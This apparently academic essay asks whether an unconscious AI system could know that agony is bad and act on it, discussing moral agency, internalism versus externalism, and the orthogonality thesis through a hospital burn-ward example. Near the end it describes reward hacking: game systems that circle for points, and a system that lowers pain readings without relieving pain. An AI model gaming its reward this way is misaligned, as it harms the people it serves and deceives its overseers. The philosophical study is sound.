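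The threshold is the treatment's harm divided by its benefit, so it rises if the treatment is dangerous. If the drug might stop the man's breathing and we put its harm at 9.6, the staff should give it only if the probability of agony is above 96%. At 95% they should withhold it, so certainty that he is in agony would change what they should do, but neither the nurse nor the system can provide that certainty.

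A more serious problem is that the system may be wrong about how much relief is worth. Suppose the treatment costs 3 and relieving the man's agony is worth 10, but the system has learned from people who understate their pain and values the relief at 2.5. It will advise against treatment even if it is certain that he is in agony, because 2.5 is less than 3.

As with the stoical patients' ratings, more data of the same kind won't correct this. Suppose that individual reports also vary randomly, with a standard deviation of 2. If the reports are independent, the average of 100 of them will typically differ from 2.5 by about 0.2, and the average of 10,000 by about 0.02. The system grows more confident in its figure, but the error of 7.5 remains.

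A different kind of evidence might reveal the error. The system could look at what patients would give up to escape their pain. If someone who rates his pain at 4 out of 10 would rather lose a hand than endure another week of it, the rating is probably too low. The system could also ask patients who have had both burns and kidney stones to compare the two.

The nurse may have an advantage here, because her experience gives her a useful check on the system's scale. If she remembers her scald, a value of 2.5 for a far worse burn may strike her as absurd, and she may be right. But her judgment needs checking too, because she is extrapolating from a small burn to a large one, and Schwitzgebel suspects that most people have a poor idea of what brings them pleasure and suffering even in everyday life. He asks, for example, whether his readers really enjoy Christmas, or feel bad while they do the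 dishes.

### Semler's argument

If the system doesn't need certainty, the question is whether it can be competent. Semler imagines a robot with every capacity its builders could want except consciousness, and argues that it could be a moral agent, meaning that it could act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does. This is a stronger claim than that the robot could judge well, but much of the argument is about judgement. Semler considers four capacities that a moral agent needs and claims that none requires experience.

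The simplest capacity is the capacity to act. Intentional action seems to require beliefs, desires and intentions, but these needn't feel like anything. Kaitlyn believes that Switzerland is a country, so she takes her passport to Zurich, though having that belief doesn't feel like anything. Thea can want a marker for the whiteboard without any feeling of wanting.

A moral agent also needs moral concepts, and having them takes more than producing the right words. Someone who can think that dogs are cute and cats are scary should also be able to think that cats are cute and dogs are scary. Someone with moral concepts should be able to tell a moral rule from a convention, such as which fork to use. Semler thinks a third-person concept of pain is enough for morality. A robot with this concept would know that people in pain want it to stop, that pain affects how they act, and that causing it is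 bad.

Raffaele Rodogno objects that nobody can fully grasp the concept of moral wrongness without moral emotions. Like Michael Smith, he uses the example of a blind woman who identifies colours with a device. Rodogno thinks she can't grasp the connections between colours and moods, because these depend on how the colours look. Semler replies that she could learn that blue calms people and study the brain mechanisms responsible. She might even work out for herself that red would suggest anger, since blood and fire are red.

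This is a good reply to Rodogno, but Semler includes "causing pain is bad" among the things the robot knows about pain, which is very close to the bridge premise that agony is bad. Semler explains what the robot could do with this knowledge, but not how it could get it. People would have to teach the robot, or it would need one of the naturalist or rationalist routes to value.

The third capacity is responsiveness to moral reasons. Aleks can take a short path home and injure a bystander, or take a longer, safe one. He has to notice that the bystander would be hurt and count this as a reason against the shorter path. He must also be able to change his decision if the facts change, such as when the bystander leaves. The system on the ward does something similar when it receives information that a drug might stop the man's breathing and lowers the dose it recommends. Semler accepts that feelings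 help people make such decisions quickly and accurately, but they can also mislead us, as when fear or self-interest makes it harder to do the right thing.

Finally, a moral agent needs moral understanding. Semler takes an account of this from Alison Hills, who lists six abilities. Suppose it is wrong to withhold morphine from the burn patient because this leaves him in agony for no good reason. Someone who understands why it is wrong can:

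1. follow another person's explanation of why it is wrong;
2. explain why it is wrong in their own words;
3. conclude that it is wrong, or probably wrong, from the fact that it leaves him in agony for no good reason;
4. draw the right conclusion from the facts of a similar case, such as a scalded child whose parents want to save money on painkillers;
5. give the right explanation when someone tells them only that withholding the morphine is wrong;
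6. give the right explanation of the conclusion about the child.

None of these abilities obviously requires experience. The fourth and sixth are especially important for competence, because someone could memorise an explanation of why it is wrong to withhold morphine from burn patients and still not know what to do about the child.

Sliwa argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* (2017) that Hills's account is too narrow, because moral understanding is the ability to know right from wrong, and a person may have that ability without being able to explain her judgements. Sliwa also argues that Hills's account fails to explain why first-hand experience is important for understanding. A woman who has been humiliated at work may notice at once when a colleague is humiliated, but struggle to say what was wrong with the remark that caused it. Semler replies that Sliwa allows for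 several routes to moral understanding, and emotional experience is only one of them. The robot would have to take another route, and its understanding might be less rich.

It could also learn from people without just taking their word. *Moral Understanding and Cooperative Testimony* distinguishes deferring to someone from learning cooperatively, and argues that cooperative testimony can be a source of moral understanding. For example, the system might tell the nurse that a night of agony is bad because it slows healing. She could answer that this leaves out the main thing, and ask it to consider a dying man whose wounds won't heal anyway. After enough such conversations, it might start to give good explanations of cases they had never discussed.

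### Whether a little experience is necessary

Semler's paper is partly a reply to Véliz (2021), who defended the opposite conclusion in *Moral zombies*. Véliz imagines beings that act just as we do, giving to charity and betraying their friends, but feel nothing. Véliz argues that they could do good and harm, as the weather can, but couldn't be moral agents. Suppose a woman asks one of them to stop stepping on her foot because it hurts, and it steps back. Véliz doubts that it has responded to the woman's reason, because it has never felt pain. To respond to such a reason, people need some idea of what pleasure and pain are like, though they don't need to have felt every kind of pain. Someone who has never given birth can still sympathise with a woman in labour.

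Semler answers with examples in which people understand why something matters although they can't imagine what it is like. We understand that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, but we have no idea what its suffering feels like. A man can understand why it matters how women are treated at work. Mel has often been sad, but a friend with depression could fairly complain if Mel claimed to understand depression on that basis. Semler concludes that our moral understanding in these cases isn't based on extrapolating from our own experiences.

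The octopus example helps Semler less than it seems to. We may not know how an octopus's pain feels, but we think of it as the same general sort of thing we have felt ourselves. Véliz claims only that we need this much experience, so an example that includes it can't show that we could do without it. Semler concedes that the people in these examples are conscious. No existing entity has moral understanding without consciousness, so the claim that such an entity is possible is partly speculative.

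Semler then puts the burden of proof on those who think some experience is necessary. They should explain why it isn't enough to know that pain is bad, and how having felt a little pain would help someone understand morality more broadly. The second demand is hard to meet. Stubbing a toe doesn't help anyone understand why it is wrong to break a promise or to give the last intensive care bed to the director's cousin. If a little experience is necessary, it is probably for understanding why suffering is bad, and other parts of morality may not depend on it.

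Véliz also argues that algorithms would make mistakes that sentient beings wouldn't. Suppose a programmer can't define suffering for an algorithm, so instructs it not to make people cry. It then rules out vaccinating children. The programmer can add an exception for vaccines, but sooner or later a case will come up that nobody thought of. This is a fair objection to simple software, but it doesn't apply to Véliz's own zombies, which would vaccinate the children because they behave exactly as we do. The nurse also relies on substitutes for suffering, such as grimaces and a fast pulse, and she is competent because she can tell when they are misleading. The system could learn to do the same, for instance by finding out how quickly a vaccinated child's distress fades and how dangerous measles is.

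Véliz is more worried about who will take the blame. If we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and use them may escape responsibility, and locking a robot in a cell as punishment would be only for show. This is a good reason to hold the hospital responsible for what it does on the system's advice. But it would apply equally if the advice were always right, so it doesn't count against the system's competence.

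Semler (2025), in *Moral Agents Unlike Us*, also argues that even if unconscious machines became reliable moral reasoners, we would sometimes have reason to want a conscious being to decide. Some decisions involve relationships or kinds of responsibility that require feelings, or require the decision-maker to be someone whose own interests count. This reason doesn't depend on humans making better decisions. If the staff had to stop treating the burn patient, for example, his brother might reasonably want the decision to come from someone who could be sorry about it.

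### Competence without explanations

Hills's abilities mostly concern explanations. Churchland, in *Rules*, doubts that people need explicit rules or explanations to behave well. A relative of his, Aunt Betty, had a stroke that destroyed her ability to produce or understand language, and Churchland believes she could no longer even think in sentences. But she could still drive, shop and cook. At family gatherings she comforted crying children and shared out the pastries fairly.

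Churchland also tells of a congressman who went on a comedy show to defend displaying the Ten Commandments in a courthouse. He called them the foundation of morality, but when the host asked him to list them, he could name only three. Churchland suspects that he was a decent man all the same. Chimpanzees have no language in which to state a rule, but an adult will scold a juvenile that steals food from an infant, and may return the food to the infant.

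Churchland thinks that moral knowledge is a skill, like playing basketball. A coach can tell a beginner to pass to whoever has the best chance of scoring, but the beginner still has to learn to recognise that player in half a second. Chess is slower, but good players don't work through explicit rules there either. With about 30 legal moves at each turn, looking ahead two moves for each player means considering about 30⁴ = 810,000 sequences. The computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 by searching through possible moves very quickly. Humans can't search that fast, and Churchland thinks that their brains instead learn, over years of practice, to recognise patterns through the combined activity of many neurons.

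If he is right, someone can have moral competence without moral understanding. Aunt Betty couldn't follow or give a spoken explanation, so she would fail at least the first two items on Hills's list, but hardly anyone would say she could no longer tell right from wrong. Having the explanations without the skill should also be possible. A system could write excellent essays about why cruelty is wrong and still fail to notice that a tired nurse was being cruel to a patient.

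This helps the unconscious reasoner in one way, because Véliz's objection about vaccines assumes that algorithms follow lists of instructions, while artificial neural networks learn from examples. But Aunt Betty's case doesn't show that feelings are unnecessary. The stroke took her language but left her feelings, so perhaps her feelings made her comfort the children.

### Learning ethics the way children learn language

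Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, thinks that a machine without feelings could learn to notice the ethically relevant features of a situation reliably and respond to them appropriately. He compares this with translation. A good system might translate "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" rather than the clumsy "snows of previous years", although it felt no nostalgia. Nobody has to program the rules of French and English into such a system, because it can learn the structure of both languages from large amounts of text. Railton suggests that machines might learn the ethical structure of situations from human behaviour in a similar way.

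He thinks children learn partly like this. By nine months, infants can work out what someone is trying to do from how that person behaves. Later they grasp that other people's desires differ from their own, then that other people can have false beliefs, and later still that people can hide their emotions. An infant may start by using its own mind as a model for other people's, but it gradually learns to represent their states separately from its own because this improves its predictions. By three or four, children question an adult's rule if they think it is unfair or causes harm.

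A machine could start at the later stage. Railton describes a kind of empathy in which a system infers people's inner states from what they do, simulates how its possible actions would affect them, and gives weight to their goals for their own sake. It wouldn't have to relive their experiences. On the ward, the machine would predict how the man would react to each possible dose and choose partly based on what he wants.

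Most of this seems achievable, but learning to predict people doesn't explain why a system would give weight to their goals for their own sake. Con artists also predict people well. Railton points out that manipulative people may do well by exploiting a community but are bad at building one that learns effectively. Self-driving cars, for example, would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage. He also thinks machines could negotiate terms of cooperation with us without feeling anything, much as companies and governments do.

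Cooperation of this kind gives a machine some reason to consider the interests of anyone it can work with. But the burn patient, a newborn and an octopus can't negotiate and have nothing to offer, so a system that had learned ethics only as terms for working together might leave them out. To include them, it would need some reason to think that agony matters whoever feels it, which is the bridge premise again. Children's development shows how much ethics can be learned, but they may get this premise partly from being hurt and comforted, so we can't infer how much a child who felt nothing could learn.

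### Tests of language models

Language models have learned from human text in roughly the way Railton describes, so testing them could help show how far such learning can go. One way is to have people rate moral advice from a model and from humans without telling them which is which.

Competence means reliably reaching correct judgements, but high ratings would show only that people approved of the model's moral advice. The raters might be responding to fluency or a sympathetic tone, and if they shared a moral error with the model, they would give it credit for the mistake. In a society that approved of slavery, a model that politely defended it might get excellent ratings.

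A test of consistency would come closer to measuring reliability. Researchers could give a model the same dilemma in different words and see whether its advice changed. The right answer can't depend on whether someone asks "Should I do it?" or "Should I refrain?" If the model's advice reversed, researchers could conclude that it was not fully competent without knowing the right answer themselves. But a model that was consistently wrong would also pass the test.

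Lu (2026), in *Meta-ethics and AI*, holds that current language models only predict the next word in a way that looks like moral judgement, and do not reason morally at all. Lu thinks that to have an ethics of its own, a system must be able to work out moral principles for itself, intend to follow them, and revise them when it finds inconsistencies. Lu defines these abilities by what a system can do, so a system could have them without being conscious, though Lu leaves open whether moral responsibility requires more.

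Lu illustrates the difference with board games. Deep Blue applied evaluations that people had designed, and few people credited it with insight into chess. AlphaGo and its successors, partly by playing against themselves, developed new strategies for Go, which professional players began to study. Lu thinks it would be hard to deny that AlphaGo had some insight into Go, even though it chose its moves by calculating which was most likely to win.

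But if a program that calculates winning chances can have insight into Go, predicting words doesn't prove that a language model has no insight into ethics. We would have to look at what the model can do. The comparison with Go is less helpful here, because AlphaGo's strange moves turned out to be good when it won. If a model reached a moral conclusion that surprised everyone, we would have no final score to check whether it was an insight or a mistake.

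Past changes in moral opinion might provide a substitute. Researchers could train a model only on texts from before the movement to abolish slavery, most of which took slavery for granted, and see whether it could work out from the descriptions of slaves' lives that slavery was wrong. If it could, it would have done more than repeat the majority view of the texts' authors. The test would work only for questions we are now confident we have answered correctly, and the researchers would have to make sure that the model wasn't just repeating the few early critics.

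Even a perfect score wouldn't show that moral knowledge is possible without any experience behind it, because conscious authors wrote the texts the model learned from. It might have learned from them that whipping hurts and that people in pain deserve help. The argument about the burn patient isn't affected, since it allows the system to learn from human reports. But this would count against treating a model's success as evidence that a mind could work out morality from physics alone.

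The models also can't serve as the test case that Semler lacks, because nobody can be sure that they have no experiences. Véliz could conclude that a model with excellent moral judgment must feel something, and Semler could say that a model with poor moral judgment wasn't intelligent enough.

### Looking for the missing experience

A more hopeful suggestion is that a sufficiently intelligent system could recognise that it lacks experience and try to get some. The nurse and thousands of patients say that nobody really understands agony without having felt it, and the system could notice that it has nothing to compare with what they describe. That would give it reason to suspect a gap, and it could then ask its builders to add whatever produces experience.

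The first difficulty is knowing what to add, since theories of consciousness conflict. The system might install artificial neurons that copy the processes that make people say they are in pain, and so believe it was in pain while feeling nothing. Even if it did feel something, it could only assume that the burn patient felt the same. It would have to make the same assumption if it ran a copy of his brain.

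The system also has to decide whether the experiment is worth the trouble. Complete certainty about the man's state was worth only 0.05 for the decision about his drug, and feeling pain itself wouldn't make the system certain about what he feels. Its own pain might be more useful for correcting a bad scale. If the system had valued relief from agony at 2.5, even moderate pain might convince it that the figure was far too low, provided that its new feelings were anything like ours.

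The experiment could be morally wrong, since it would create a new being that can suffer. If the system already believes that suffering is bad, it has a reason to avoid causing any, so it should run the experiment only if it can't learn what it needs from people's reports, and should start with something mild and brief. A system without that belief would lack this reason to be careful, and might learn from the experiment why it should have been careful. In either case, the system's judgements might improve, but it would no longer be an unconscious reasoner.

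## Whether knowing what is good moves a mind to act on it

Suppose the hospital lets the system control the burn patient's infusion pump. The system reports that he is in agony, that agony is bad and that it ought to raise his dose, but it doesn't raise it. The pump works and the drug is safe, but the system has no inclination to act on its conclusion.

Some philosophers, called internalists, think that nobody can sincerely make a moral judgement without being at least a little motivated to act on it, though depression or a stronger desire may stop them from acting. They would deny that a mind with no such motive had really concluded that something is good. Externalists think that moral judgements move most people, but that someone could make one and not care.

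The dispute matters because knowing something normally involves believing it. If the unmoved system hasn't judged that agony is bad, it doesn't know this, however well it argues. But the system's indifference doesn't count against its knowledge if externalism is true. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites the 2020 PhilPapers survey, in which about 41% of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned towards internalism and about 45% favoured externalism.

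### Smith's argument from changes of mind

Michael Smith defended a form of internalism in his 1994 book *The Moral Problem*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) illustrates his argument with Jones, who protests outside an abortion clinic because she thinks abortion is wrong. If someone convinces her that it is permissible, we expect her to stop protesting. In good and strong-willed people, a change in moral judgement reliably leads to a change in motivation.

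Internalists can easily explain why Jones's motivation changes when she changes her mind, since they think motivation comes with moral judgement. Externalists need to explain it with a desire that Jones had all along and kept after changing her mind. Smith thinks this could only be the desire to do whatever is right, which he calls a fetish. He argues that good people want their children to be happy and their patients to be comfortable, and not only because morality requires it.

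Philosophers call the desire to do whatever is right *de dicto*. A *de re* desire is for the particular thing that is in fact right, such as an end to this man's pain. Lerm (2024) explains in *What is moral fetishism?* that Kant thought an action earns moral praise when someone does it because it is right, and that the charge of fetishism has become a popular objection to this view.

Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects Smith's defence of internalism. He suggests that a good person may tend to form a new desire whenever she judges that something is right, without having a general desire to do right. Sigrún Svavarsdóttir thinks that good people do have a general desire to be moral, but that it can produce a wish to help someone that then lasts on its own. *Smith on moral fetishism* (1997) denies that wanting to do what is right is a fetish, and Bosco (2025) doubts that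 the fetishism charge defeats externalism.

A doctor who wants to stop the burn patient's pain and also wants him to hear his brother has conflicting desires. If she also wants to do the right thing, whatever it is, she has a reason to keep thinking about which matters more. Externalists can therefore use the desire to do right to explain why good people's motives change with their judgements. Smith's argument also starts from people who are already good, so it can't show that an indifferent machine has made no judgement.

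Smith's own version of internalism doesn't imply this either. He thinks someone who judges that she ought to do something is either motivated to do it or practically irrational. The system may be irrational but could still have judged correctly.

### The amoralist

David Brink defends externalism, the view that moral judgements do not motivate by their nature, by appealing to the amoralist, who agrees that he ought to help the injured but asks why he should care. We seem to understand such a person, but if externalism were false, he would be as impossible as a married bachelor. Brink thinks the force of moral judgements depends on people's psychology. If sympathy is a deep and common human trait, as Hume thought, most people will want to do what they think is right, although nothing guarantees that everyone will.

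Internalists reply that the amoralist only seems to make moral judgements. R. M. Hare thought such a person uses "wrong" in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. A criminal hoping for a shorter sentence might tell a judge that what he did was "wrong" in this sense.

This explanation doesn't fit every case. The Encyclopedia describes a woman who works for twenty years to help the sick and poor, decides she has done enough, and loses all motivation. She still thinks she ought to help, and it would be odd if "ought" had changed its meaning for her when she lost interest.

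Some internalists accept that she makes a moral judgement because her earlier judgements of the same kind did motivate her. Others count a belief as moral if beliefs like it motivate people in the believer's community. On that view the system's beliefs could count as moral, since it learned "ought" from people whose moral beliefs do motivate them. It could rely on those people for the concept, as Burge's patient relied on his doctor for "arthritis", though we might doubt whether a machine on a ward belongs to the community.

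Externalists also point to real people. Bromwich (2013) mentions psychopaths and people with depression. Adina Roskies cites patients with damage to the ventromedial cortex, a region towards the front of the brain. They reason about moral questions at a normal level but often fail to act on their answers, and their skin doesn't show the usual electrical response to emotionally charged stimuli. Roskies infers that they make moral judgements without being motivated to act on them. Critics reply that the patients may be motivated after all, or may no longer have moral concepts. Even if Roskies is right, the patients presumably learned moral words before their injury, when their feelings were still normal, whereas the system never had such feelings.

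Internalism can also threaten the nurse's knowledge. According to Hume's theory of motivation, no belief can move anyone without a desire. If that's right, and moral judgements necessarily motivate, then moral judgements aren't beliefs. The nurse's judgement that agony is bad would express something like a desire, so she wouldn't know that agony is bad either.

An internalist who wants to keep her moral knowledge could reject Hume's theory and hold that some beliefs motivate by themselves. But then the system's belief might also motivate it, without sympathy. Or the internalist could follow Smith and allow that irrational people make moral judgements without being moved to act. In that case, the indifferent system could also have made a moral judgement.

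An internalist who credits the nurse with knowledge but denies it to the system needs a reason to think the system has missed something. Some opponents of Hume's theory think that anyone who sees a situation completely will have the right motive, so they regard indifference as a failure to understand.

### Pearce on ignorance and cruelty

David Pearce (2012) thinks that a mind which completely understood other beings' experiences could not be hostile to them. In *The Biointelligence Explosion*, he imagines an unconscious machine that might fill the universe with bliss or misery, depending on its program, and that "can't know or care" about the beings it affects. He argues that a mind which doesn't know suffering first-hand is ignorant of part of nature, and therefore isn't fully superintelligent.

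The claim about ignorance depends partly on what counts as superintelligence. *Empathetic Super-Intelligence* quotes Pearce as saying that a being which doesn't understand that others are as real as you or me is ignorant, and that a superintelligence is by definition not ignorant. But the system on the ward has good reason to believe that other people have experiences. It doesn't know what those experiences are like.

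Pearce (2020), in *Humans and Intelligent Machines*, goes further and claims that experience is "literally inconceivable to a digital zombie". He compares calling such a machine generally intelligent to calling someone intelligent who can't grasp basic arithmetic. But that person gets sums wrong, whereas the system can predict what patients will report and what will relieve them, and it can use borrowed concepts to think about their pain. The comparison would be stronger if the system's ignorance led to mistakes, and the most likely mistake is misjudging how bad agony is. Pearce has good reason to call the system ignorant of something, but that doesn't show that it can't know agony is bad.

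One objection to Pearce's claim about hostility is that cruel people know what pain is like. A torturer who was once burned may choose fire for exactly that reason. Pearce grants that sociopaths know their victims suffer, but replies that they don't grasp the victim's pain as they grasp their own. People with mirror-touch synaesthesia come closer, because they may feel a stab of pain when they see someone cut himself. Pearce thinks you can't wantonly hurt people if you feel their pain as yours.

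A torturer who felt every burn he inflicted would probably stop, but perhaps only to end his own pain, which he could also do by looking away or taking a painkiller before work. A nurse who felt her patients' pain might ask for a transfer from the burns ward. Pearce could answer that the torturer who takes the painkiller no longer fully understands his victim. But that full understanding would still have given him a motive to get rid of it, and not necessarily a motive to help.

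Understanding a pain also doesn't seem to require being in pain. The nurse knows what her scald was like, and remembering it doesn't hurt. People often care less about a pain they have had than about one they will have next week, although they know the past pain much better. If a person can know a pain well and care little about it, a mind could presumably know the burn patient's pain as well as the nurse knows her old scald and feel no urge to relieve it.

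Pearce might object that this isn't complete understanding because it leaves out the urge to make the pain stop. But if he includes concern in what he means by understanding, then complete understanding excludes indifference by definition. His claim is most plausible as a prediction about creatures like us. If humans felt each other's injuries, there would probably be much less cruelty, but that doesn't show that every possible mind would respond the same way.

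Pearce doesn't promise that such a mind would do what people want. He says that it might turn someone's matter and energy into a "blissful smart angel", regardless of that person's own plans. He also doesn't claim that an unconscious machine would be cruel. It could behave kindly or harmfully, and we couldn't tell which from its lack of feeling.

### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, states the orthogonality thesis: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can ..." By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and his examples include counting the grains of sand on Boracay. The thesis implies that we can infer almost nothing about what an agent ultimately wants from how intelligent it is.

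The thesis has exceptions. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong points out that an agent whose goal was to become much less capable wouldn't stay intelligent for long. He defends a restricted version, which excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence or are too complex to use. Anyone who denies even this version would have to say that some simple goal couldn't be built into a capable machine, even by a society with a million years and every incentive to try.

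Bostrom's argument for the orthogonality thesis doesn't depend on the view that value judgements can't be true or false, though Pearce traces the thesis to that view. Bostrom says the thesis could hold even if there were objective moral facts and anyone who fully understood them was necessarily motivated to act on them, because an agent could be excellent at choosing means while lacking a faculty it needed to understand those facts.

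The system on the ward could be an agent of this kind. Suppose that only someone who has felt something bad can fully comprehend that agony is bad, and that anyone who fully comprehends this wants to relieve agony. The system could still plan the treatment of every burn patient in the country, but it would never acquire the desire to relieve agony, because it would never fully comprehend that agony is bad. Bostrom and Pearce could agree about everything the system knows and does, and disagree only about whether to call it superintelligent.

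Bostrom describes other ways for the thesis to hold even if beliefs can motivate. A system might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh the motivation from its moral beliefs. For example, it might know that agony is bad and have some inclination to relieve the man, but care more about keeping the drug bill down. Or a highly intelligent system might have nothing like our beliefs and desires.

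These possibilities differ in how much the system knows. The system that cares more about the drug bill might know everything the nurse knows about agony. A system that can't fully understand the moral facts knows less than she does, and one with nothing like beliefs may not know anything in the ordinary sense. So the orthogonality thesis doesn't show that a machine could have complete moral knowledge and remain indifferent.

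Olle Häggström considers an argument against the orthogonality thesis that combines realism and internalism. If there are moral truths, if a superintelligence can discover them, and if moral judgement necessarily motivates, then a superintelligence will be motivated to act morally. Dung replies that internalism only tells us what counts as a moral judgement. Suppose a machine declares that killing is wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips. A strict internalist will conclude that the machine never sincerely judged killing to be wrong, but it will still have killed everyone.

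On a different argument, good reasoning would itself produce the motives. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith argued that ideal reasoners would all come to want the same things for their own sake. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) calls that attempt a failure. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who consider each other's arguments as carefully as they can and still disagree. One remains a utilitarian, who wants the best total outcome, and the other bases morality on principles people could agree to. To say which of them had reasoned from credible premises, we would already have to know what is desirable.

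Smith now tries to derive moral requirements from what it is to be an agent that can know the world and satisfy its desires. If that works, the requirements may apply to an unconscious reasoner. But Smith ranks agents from better to worse by how well they respond to reasons, so his argument wouldn't guarantee that the reasoner did what it had reason to do.

### Two things the system could want

If desires are defined by their function, an unconscious reasoner can have them. Armstrong suggests an informal test, that an agent has a goal if it reaches similar outcomes from very different starting points. If the system raises the man's dose, calls a nurse when the pump jams, and orders more of the drug when the supply runs low, then by this test relieving him is one of its goals.

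It could have either of the desires that Smith contrasts. To find out which, the staff could try changing its moral beliefs. Suppose they convince it that the man should be awake for his brother even though he will be in pain. If it wants only to do whatever is right, it will reduce the sedation and stop looking for alternatives. If it wants this man not to suffer, it will keep looking for a drug that relieves the pain and leaves him awake.

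The staff would also need to check that the system wanted to relieve his pain, not just lower his pain signature. They could offer it a drug that suppresses the signature but not the pain. If it uses the drug and considers the problem solved, it never wanted to relieve his pain. This test requires the system to have a concept of pain beyond the scanner reading, but a concept borrowed from people who have felt pain could be enough.

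Smith's account of desire may be more demanding. He thinks that wanting something for its own sake involves being disposed both to act and to be pleased when one imagines it. If being pleased has to feel like something, the system can have only the disposition to act. We might then hesitate to say that it cared about the man, but it could still operate the pump.

A system that wants only to do whatever is right relies on its moral beliefs to decide what to do, so an administrator who persuaded it that burn patients' pain didn't matter could stop it from treating them. A direct desire to relieve suffering would protect it against that argument, but might also make it ignore a patient's good reasons for refusing sedation.

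Humans usually have some of both desires, and Brink can appeal to sympathy to explain why. An unconscious reasoner would have to get them another way, perhaps through reinforcement learning, in which its designers choose what to reward. Dung notes that game-playing systems have learned to move in circles collecting points instead of playing as their designers intended. Similarly, a hospital that rewarded low pain readings might get a system that was very good at lowering them, even though the system might know that this was not what the patients needed.
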